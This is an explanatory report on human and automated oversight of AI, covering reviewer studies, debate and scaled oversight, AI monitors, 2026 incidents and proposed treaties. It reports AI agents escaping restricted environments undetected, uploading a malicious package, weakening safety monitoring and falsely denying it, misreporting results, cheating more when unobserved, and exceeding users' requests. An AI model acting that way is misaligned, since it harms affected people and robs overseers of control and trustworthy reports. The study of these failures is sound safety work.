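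If that is right, human review will help less as AI systems improve, unless people's role changes too. But in more than 95% of the systems in this analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, whereas a trained overseer watches for trouble and can stop the machine. The scores also barely reflect how serious the errors were, and an overseer who prevents one death may be well worth having even if they also overturn several correct decisions without causing harm.

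*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found a similar pattern in 420 newer papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the figures, and the human checks on their work were small. The agreement between two nearly separate sets of studies makes the general pattern more credible, though not the exact numbers.

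### Checking the work of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a series of actions, so its overseer has more to check than a single answer. *Looks Fine to Me* also reports an experiment in which 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The experimenters made sure that some of the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke a stated requirement. They told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

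Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an employer would have learned little by asking them whether they had checked the work properly.

Programming knowledge mattered more than familiarity with AI. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This fits the knee study, where specialists were least likely to follow the AI's mistakes.

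In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as dealing with email and getting to the airport. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages. People who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and let 94.1% of the necessary actions through.

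Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who had to review every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent then asked about an overreaching action, they approved it two times in three. They still felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

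Some people may have wanted the actions they approved. Almost nine in ten of those who approved every action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Yan's figures therefore probably overstate how often people missed something they would have objected to.

### When review adds errors

Amoroso's premise that human involvement reduces risk fails if reviewers overturn too many correct decisions. The more accurate the system is, the fewer correct decisions they can overturn before they add more errors than they fix. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and 1% of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors leaves 40. If the same reviewer overturns 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions, that adds 198 new errors, and the total rises from 100 to 238. The reviewer reduces the total only by overturning fewer than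 60 of the correct decisions, or about 0.6%.

The table repeats the calculation with real figures from the knee study and Yan's experiment, scaled to 10,000 decisions. For Yan's experiment, an error is an overreaching action that went ahead or a necessary one that the user blocked.

| | System's error rate | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Errors before review | Errors after review |
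|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative reviewer | 1% | 60% | 2% | 100 | 238 |
| Clinicians reading knee scans | 9.1% | 67% | 0.7% | 910 | 360 |
| Users approving every agent action | 39% | 60% | 5.9% | 3,890 | 1,930 |

Review helped in both experiments, but both systems were wrong fairly often. If only 1% of the agent's actions had been overreach, and Yan's users had still blocked the same shares of overreaching and acceptable actions, errors would have risen from 100 to about 620 per 10,000 actions. At those rates, their review reduces errors only if more than about 9% of actions are overreach. For the clinicians, the threshold is an error rate of about 1%. The true thresholds are probably higher, because people tend to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer.

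The calculation weights all errors equally, but they seldom do equal harm. In the example, the reviewer prevents 60 errors and causes 198, so review is still worthwhile if each error it prevents does more than 3.3 times as much harm as each one it causes. Blocking a payment that the customer can make again a minute later may do little harm compared with letting a fraud through. With benefits claims, wrongly refusing a family may be worse than wrongly paying one.

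A reviewer who sees only doubtful cases can do better. Suppose the system marks 500 of its 10,000 decisions as uncertain, and these include half of the 100 errors. A reviewer with the same habits then catches 30 of those 50 errors and wrongly overturns 9 of the 450 correct decisions, so the total number of errors falls from 100 to 79. Whoever adopts this arrangement would have to accept that the other 50 errors go unreviewed.

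### Overseers and discriminatory recommendations

Human oversight is also supposed to protect people from discrimination, which a count of errors may not reveal. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre) tested whether it does, with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which person in each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep it. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

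A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The experimenters told each AI user which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI, which discriminated, as readily as the fair one. Those who decided without AI somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led people to discriminate against Italians. The fair AI did not remove nationality bias, partly because the professionals overrode it in favour of the applicants they preferred.

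Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals followed neither system closely, and most would have earned more by following either one completely. The same overseer can therefore trust a bad recommendation too much and a good one too little, so a general instruction to be more sceptical could make that overseer's decisions worse.

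The professionals' incentives may explain part of the result. They were paid for performance, and the generic AI predicted the applicants' performance better than the fair one did. Real employers also reward results. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they lacked fitting intentions, which a better screen or more statistics training would not have given them.

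### Whether explanations help

The Joint Research Centre's experiment is evidence against the idea that understanding an AI's outputs gives overseers more control by helping them reject wrong ones. The screen explained the outputs by showing how much each characteristic had counted for or against an applicant. Users of the generic AI could therefore see that it was marking women down, but they still followed its recommendations.

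Clinicians did no better in an American study in the medical journal JAMA. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Jabbour and co-authors gave clinicians in 13 states nine written cases of hospital patients, some with predictions from a deliberately biased AI model. The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy. MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that explanations based on the patients' images did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

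Practice does not necessarily make explanations more useful. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people received an explanation of how an algorithm worked and used the algorithm over several rounds, but did not learn to disregard its poor recommendations.

Haduong and Smith's results are more mixed. One group of workers saw no explanation, another saw highlighted words that counted towards "genuine" or "fake", and a third read a short justification written by ChatGPT. The third group was the most accurate. Without extra pressure, its members became better at both accepting right advice and resisting wrong advice, but this benefit disappeared under pressure. Across all the conditions, workers resisted wrong advice less when they saw explanations. ChatGPT could write a justification for either answer, so a persuasive justification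 was no evidence that the answer was right.

A clearer account of what an agent has done may have a similar drawback. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. People given a standard list of the agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

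The two large analyses seem to conflict on whether AI explanations help people. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. In 2026, they found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations. They call the newer finding exploratory, and it does not show that people rejected more wrong outputs. If a system is usually right, an explanation that simply makes people trust it more will raise their scores.

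These experiments give little support to the idea that explaining an output lets a person control it. The overseers received only highlighted words, weights from an approximate second model, or plausible text, so the experiments did not test whether understanding the mechanism would help. Even a perfect account of the mechanism might not be enough. A doctor who knows which part of a scan led the network to predict a torn ligament still has to know what a torn ligament looks like to check the result. Specialists and advanced programmers did better, which suggests that knowing the task matters at least as much as understanding the model.

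### Green's case against oversight rules

In 2022 Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they rest on a false and "uninterrogated assumption: that people are able to effectively oversee algorithmic decision-making" (quoted by Wilson and colleagues). If people cannot do this, requiring oversight leaves flawed systems in place and gives the public a false sense of security.

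Green thinks such rules can do more harm than no rule. Suppose a government wants software that flags families for investigation, and tests show that the software is often wrong. An oversight rule lets the government answer that a caseworker reviews every flag, when it would otherwise have to defend the errors or abandon the software. The rule makes the software acceptable without improving it, and the government and the vendor can blame the caseworker when a family is harmed.

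Green proposes to replace this with two-stage institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the system only if they approved. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since most current rules assume that oversight works until something goes wrong.

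The proposal could delay software that would reduce errors. Officials working without software also make mistakes, and few agencies have ever had to prove that those officials decide well. If approval took three years, the public would live with the old error rate until then. A fair version of Green's test would compare the new arrangement with the one it replaces.

### What can improve oversight

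Defenders of oversight rules reply that people fail because organisations give them impossible jobs. The strongest evidence for this is how much results vary. Clinicians corrected two thirds of an AI's mistakes on knee scans. The Parliament Magazine, although it supports compulsory tests, cites child welfare experts in Britain who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. A general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too strong.

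The evidence for particular remedies is uneven. More time probably helps, since the time limit in Haduong and Smith's study did harm. *Looks Fine to Me* also found that people spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they recognised a silent defect (10.8 minutes) as on those where they missed it (5.8), but this is weaker evidence because fixing a defect also takes time. In *Check the box!*, a study of software-assisted hiring, the quality of people's decisions depended on how intensively they checked the software's recommendations.

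Warnings can help too. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, found that people told about the risk of AI error took on less of an AI system's bias. But many errors remained in the knee study despite its warnings, and the warnings in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not make people less likely to follow the discriminatory system. Motive may be one reason for the difference, since a warning is most useful to a person who already wants to avoid the mistake.

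People seem to become more alert after seeing a failure, though perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, the programmers fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an organisation that plants known errors to test its reviewers should do so continually. The programmers also fixed 51% of silent defects after seeing their first-round results, up from 28% before. The increase may be due to feedback or practice.

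Designers can also keep bad advice from reaching the overseer. The researchers in the knee study identified a range of AI scores in which the diagnosis was more likely to mislead clinicians than to help them. They estimated that withholding the AI's diagnosis for the 16 scans in that range would have prevented 41.7% of the errors they attributed to automation bias, while losing only 3.2% of the AI's useful corrections. However, total errors would have fallen by only 8.6%, and the researchers calculated these figures after the study rather than testing the method in a new trial. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar method in which a second model decides which predictions to withhold.

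People and machines can also handle different parts of a task. At Buijsman's health insurer, for example, software pays the clear claims and employees examine the rest without its help. The 2026 analysis found better results in experiments that divided the work this way, although those experiments may also have differed from the others in other respects.

Giving overseers authority is the least tested remedy. None of these experiments compared overseers who could safely overrule their employer's system with overseers who could not. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing series from the EU's data protection supervisor, recommends stable, healthy and fair working conditions for overseers and warns against assuming that they will have the right intentions. This advice is reasonable, but we don't know how many errors it would prevent.

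Green and his critics could therefore agree that if design, training and time make oversight work, an agency should be able to show this with its own staff and system before anyone relies on it. Yan's experiment shows the risk of skipping this step, since rules set in advance looked like an improvement but blocked less.

Such a test would be large but feasible. To measure how many errors reviewers catch when 1% of decisions are wrong, testers could hide 100 known errors among 9,900 decisions known to be correct. If the reviewers caught 60 of the errors, the true catch rate would probably lie between 50% and 70%. At a minute per case, the work would take about 167 hours, or just over eight hours for each of 20 reviewers. Raising the share of errors to one in three would save time but keep the reviewers unusually alert. The testers would also have to plant the kinds of error that the system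 makes, which they may not yet know if the system is new.

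## Overseeing systems more capable than their overseers

To measure how many errors an overseer catches, testers must know the right answers. Those are difficult to establish when an AI system is better at a task than anyone available to check it. Some people conclude that human oversight of frontier AI will become nominal, meaning that a person will still approve the system's actions but without any basis for doing so.

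### The argument from superior capability

The argument has three premises:

1. To oversee a system, a person must be able to tell its good actions from its bad ones.
2. A person cannot do this if the system far exceeds them at the task or acts too fast for them to follow.
3. A person who cannot judge the system's actions can only approve them.

Suppose an AI agent runs an electricity grid and asks an engineer to approve 300 changes an hour, which leaves 12 seconds for each. The agent proposes to disconnect a healthy power line. It may have predicted an overload that no engineer would have foreseen, or it may be making a mistake. If earlier proposals turned out well, the engineer will probably approve this one too. The engineer can block the change, and so has the causal power that Sterz and colleagues require, but lacks the epistemic access needed to judge whether to block it.

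People can also control a system by limiting it, so the first premise is too strong. The grid's equipment could block any change that leaves a hospital without a backup supply, whether or not the engineer spots the danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that enforced permissions can prevent some harmful actions without anyone identifying each one.

The third premise leaves out the option of refusing. An engineer who blocks every change they cannot judge keeps control, but the grid loses most of the benefit of using the agent. A company whose competitors approve everything may not accept that loss for long. Its engineers would then approve changes they cannot judge, as much because of commercial pressure as because of the agent's ability.

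The second premise is the most disputed. Its critics argue that checking a result can be easier than producing it, that people can divide the work into parts they can check, and that other AI systems can help them.

### Checking and dividing the work

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A sudoku that takes an hour to solve takes a minute to check, and computers confirmed the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis although no person had followed every step. For now, AI also seems to be strongest at tasks like these, so it tends to exceed people where they can most easily check its work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers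 unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

A result is not always safe to accept just because a computer can score it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 model seemed almost unbelievably honest. The automatic graders had flagged a few solutions as cheating, and peralice at first suspected a fault in the graders, but the model had misreported some of the numbers in its own code. Other tasks are nearly as hard to check as to do. To judge a 30-year plan for a pension system, an overseer would have to make much the same forecasts as the system that wrote it.

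People can sometimes make a task checkable by approving rules instead of individual actions. Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 changes a day to a bank's payment software. No team could review them all, but the bank's engineers can approve a rule that no payment may leave an account twice, and a program can test every change against it. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) recommends this approach because such rules are short, stable and far fewer than the changes.

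However, the rules cover only the harms someone thought of. Changes that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. One change might record customers' names in a log, and another might send the log to an outside contractor. Each could pass its own check, but together they would leak personal data.

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* adds that an agent should not gain authority just because it is more capable. Even if it has better foresight than the engineers, the project's owners have to answer for the costs and risks, so the decision remains theirs. This is a good reason to keep people in charge, but it does not help them judge what the agent proposes.

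### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. If one system presents a million-step calculation with a wrong result, the judge cannot read it all, but the opponent can point out which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, one step remains for the judge to check. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), debate with optimal play can answer any question in a class called PSPACE, even with a judge limited to fast computations. PSPACE consists roughly of the problems that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needed an extremely long time.

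Real debaters may not play optimally. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) points out that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once training on the judge's verdicts is complete, while experiments usually prompt existing models to debate. Debate can also produce obfuscated arguments, which are wrong although neither debater can find the faulty step. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites later mathematical work on the conditions under which debate remains sound despite such arguments.

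In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They had language models play four games in which a "Houdini" tries to defeat oversight and a "Guard" tries to prevent this. In the debate game, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdinis. In the others, the Guard tries to find malicious code in a program, identify a secret killer among villagers, or stop an AI from escaping a fictional company.

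Each model received a rating for its skill in each role, on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Houdini's rating is d points higher than the Guard's, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

so a Guard who is 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points above the Guard's. The result was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for finding the killer, 10.0% for malicious code and 9.4% for the escape. The figure for debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time.

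The detailed results are more encouraging. Judges did better when they were more capable, but debaters did not, which Engels and colleagues expected because the debaters oppose each other. In the code game, more capable Houdinis more often wrote malicious code that worked, but their working code was no harder to detect. Oversight therefore depends on the task's design as well as the gap in ability.

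Engels and colleagues also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Under the formula, this works best where checking is already easier than cheating. Suppose each point of general ability is worth one point in the game. If the game favours neither side, the Guard has a 9% chance of overseeing a Houdini 400 points stronger. Two steps of 200 points have a 24% chance each, but only a 6% chance of both succeeding. If the game's design gives the Guard a 400-point advantage, the single step succeeds 50% of the time, and the two smaller steps both succeed 58% of the time.

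These figures are rough. They come from fitted curves, the games are simple, and researchers told the models to deceive. The Guards were also AI models, so the study did not measure how human judges would do. *The Oversight Game* similarly describes the 2024 experiments with weaker AI judges as showing that such oversight can work but breaks down when the capability gap becomes too large.

### One AI system monitoring another

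Companies already use AI to oversee AI because people cannot read everything agents do. After Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, it searched about 481 million records of model activity. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed them. A person spending one minute on each of those records and working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years.

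A monitor often reads both an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, summarises findings that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best. As models become able to do more without written reasoning, a monitor can learn less by reading that reasoning.

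The institute also tested monitors that saw only a model's actions. In the simulation with the weakest protections, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts to leave its restricted environment succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the most complex attempts, and the institute still considers monitoring useful.

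An AI monitor can greatly extend what people are able to check, but someone has to establish how far to trust it. Planted errors used to test human reviewers could also test monitors, at least for kinds of misconduct people already know about.

### What the incidents of 2026 showed

The break-ins that Anthropic investigated happened during cybersecurity exercises between January and July 2026. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers replayed parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the systems were real, it usually continued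 and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The developers' functional understanding of their models had important gaps. Anthropic had found no sign of misconduct this severe in its checks before release. It had never tested the models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted area. In July it said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it thought it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written.

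Asking a model directly may not help either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a separate incident at UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. An overseer who relied on those answers would have expected it not to attack.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as was then its usual practice, so that incident was not due to a misconfiguration. It also reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute has since changed its test environments. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it says these environments must prevent harm whether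 or not models behave as expected.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. Monitors that can block actions in progress caught this behaviour reliably. One that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic believes isolating the tests from the internet, as intended, would have prevented all four incidents.

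These events are weak evidence for the argument from superior capability, because the overseers lacked attention and secure barriers more than ability. A security engineer reading the record would probably have recognised an attack on a real company, but nobody stepped in during runs that lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. An overseer's power to intervene is of little use if the system can disable the monitoring that would alert them. Engineers can reduce this risk without understanding how the model works internally by putting the monitor on equipment that the agent has no permission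 to change.

### Models that suspect they are being tested

凤凰网科技 reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one of the British institute's tests. This alone does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. How well the tests represent its normal behaviour also depends on how often it has the same suspicion in ordinary use. If that rate were also about 96%, its behaviour in tests could still be fairly representative, but if it were 5%, the tests would mostly show how the model behaves when it thinks someone is checking.

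Evidence about how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour is only beginning to appear. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measurement in which investigators used interpretability tools to read a model's internal states. They linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit records, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did little to estimate the size of the effect, or whether it made the model's behaviour better or worse.

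peralice measured the effect in a small experiment and called the results very tentative. On a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time. After peralice added a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. A regulator who saw only the 7% would underestimate the problem by a factor of almost five.

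In the break-ins, Mythos 5 made the opposite error and treated real surroundings as a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that developers treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of a fault, even if the model wrote that nothing was at stake.

Testers may also be unable to find the limits of what a model can do. In June, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of frontier AI, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities from the results. Under the EU's AI Act, overseers of high-risk systems should understand the systems' relevant capacities and limitations. A provider can describe these reasonably well for a narrow system such as hiring software, but even specialist testers cannot always do so for the most capable general-purpose models.

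### Whether institutions can adapt

Institutions have long supervised people who know more than they do. A medicines regulator does not need to know more chemistry than the companies it oversees, because it can demand trials, inspect records and withdraw a drug. A judge who knows nothing about bridges can hear engineers from both sides. The argument that superior capability undermines oversight is based on the case of one overseer facing one system, and is less convincing when the overseer is an organisation with time, rival experts and the power to refuse.

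Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects appear. They want serious institutional reform and a society better able to withstand failures. For example, a power company that can run its grid by hand for a week can disconnect a faulty agent without causing a blackout. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that high-stakes fields adopt AI slowly, partly because opaque models are hard to validate. Overseers in those fields may therefore have time to prepare.

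This view is most persuasive for hospitals, courts and other places where somebody must approve a new use. It is less reassuring about AI developers, whose models can cause harm before any customer adopts them. The incidents of 2026, for example, all happened during testing.

The response to those incidents partly supports the view that institutions adapt. Anthropic added tests, strengthened its monitoring and gave METR wide access to investigate. It found the fourth incident, which its first search had missed, while gathering records for METR. But Anthropic made these improvements after real break-ins, and an institution can learn this way only if it survives the failure.

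Other writers want supervision to continue throughout a system's use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should centre on staged release, live data and repeated authorisation, because tests before release are not enough. This would help with faults that appear gradually, but only if someone notices them. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

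### The case for not building such systems

Others think that people can keep control only by not building systems that far exceed them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they called for a halt. On this view, institutions cannot learn by trial and error, because the first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct it. Limits on what a system can affect may also fail, since a system more capable than the people who designed those limits might find a weakness in them or persuade someone to remove them.

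Even a small risk in each round of oversight can add up to a likely loss of control. Engels and colleagues calculate that if each round has a chance p of failing permanently, the chance of keeping control through n rounds is (1 − p)^n. With p at 10% and a new generation of AI every six months, that chance falls below half after seven generations, or three and a half years. With p at 1 in 10,000, it stays above half for more than 6,900 generations. Expert views of the risk differ even more widely than these two values. Engels and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the risk of losing control at 10 to 20%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it negligible. The formula also assumes that the risk stays constant, but experience could lower it and more capable AI could raise it.

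Kapoor and colleagues object that many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics ignore the obstacles between a powerful model and its effects on the world. For example, a model cannot run a factory that nobody has connected to it. Defenders of a halt can answer that agents are useful, so companies are connecting them to more and more systems and removing some of those obstacles themselves. A halt would also mean giving up whatever medicines and other benefits the stronger systems might have produced.

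The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether outside limits would hold against a much more capable system, and whether people would survive the first time those limits failed. Evidence from current systems cannot answer either question. Anthropic's tests leaked because of a configuration error, so the leak does not show how well a properly built barrier would hold against a stronger model.

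Even a decision not to build such systems depends on recognising them in time. If testers cannot establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, developers may unknowingly pass the point at which oversight fails, which is a reason to stop well before it. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI, a position between a halt and unrestricted development. It would let developers build stronger models as long as monitors could still follow what the models do. By that standard, the decline that UK AISI measured would already be a reason for developers to change course.

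## Proposed agreements on frontier AI and how compliance could be checked

No treaty deals specifically with frontier AI. Between September and November 2026, governments, AI companies and the United Nations issued several texts on keeping such systems safe and under human control. None of these texts is binding, and they contain little about how to check that people have kept control. Researchers have drafted stricter treaties. Compliance with these would be easier to check, mostly because they limit how companies build AI systems and contain little about how people supervise them.

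### What the proposals say about control

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) states that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The signatories asked companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. However, the appeal cannot make testing mandatory, and it does not commit states that explore the institution to creating it.

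The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November is more specific about developers. In the version in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to mechanisms that "shut down model operations within their control", including during training and internal use, though the declaration does not demand human control in general. This commitment therefore covers the period before release, which the Council of Europe's convention largely leaves out. The words "within their control" exclude copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Developers also promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

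On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica (2026), it would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres wants states to develop it within a year. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor would have to complete it.

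Britain, which will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. The first is that AI should follow people's wishes and that people should be able to "tell when it is going wrong and step in". Of all these texts, this one comes closest to defining control, since it covers both an overseer's knowledge and the power to intervene. It may also promise too much. Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The compact has no agreed text yet, and G20 declarations are political commitments without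 legal force.

These proposals leave open which humans should have control. If a company's executives can stop a model whenever they like, it is under human control, even though the governments and citizens it affects may have no control over it. Guterres complained in Barbados that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons". Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed, when asked, that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said this should be a condition of sale. Such a switch would protect Barbados from a faulty service it had bought, but not from an AI agent attacking its banks from servers abroad.

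### Who has not joined

The United States and China did not sign the September appeal (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026), and they were also missing when the Paris Call came out. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, but in September President Donald Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by a campaign group. That month Trump also brought together executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

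China's reasons are harder to establish. It has promoted its own international AI organisation since 2025, so its absence does not show that it opposes all international rules. A country that has not signed may also do so later. Britain, France and Japan were not among the original signatories in September but signed the Paris Call seven weeks later.

According to French President Emmanuel Macron, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call by 23 November. Google and Meta did not sign. The Brussels Times reports that the heads of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia want AI development to continue at full speed, while executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown.

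### Draft treaties to prohibit superintelligence

Some people want states to prohibit the most capable AI systems until someone can show how to control them. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it will be done "safely and controllably".

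A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty. Under this draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require monitoring of those that use more than 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make compliance harder to verify.

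The limit is very strict. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, or 20 times the limit. States that ratified the treaty would have to impose its limits on their companies. The drafters wrote in 2025 that the political will for the treaty did not yet exist.

Aguirre has since called for measures a government could take without a treaty. They include licences for AI companies, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

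### Using the law that already exists

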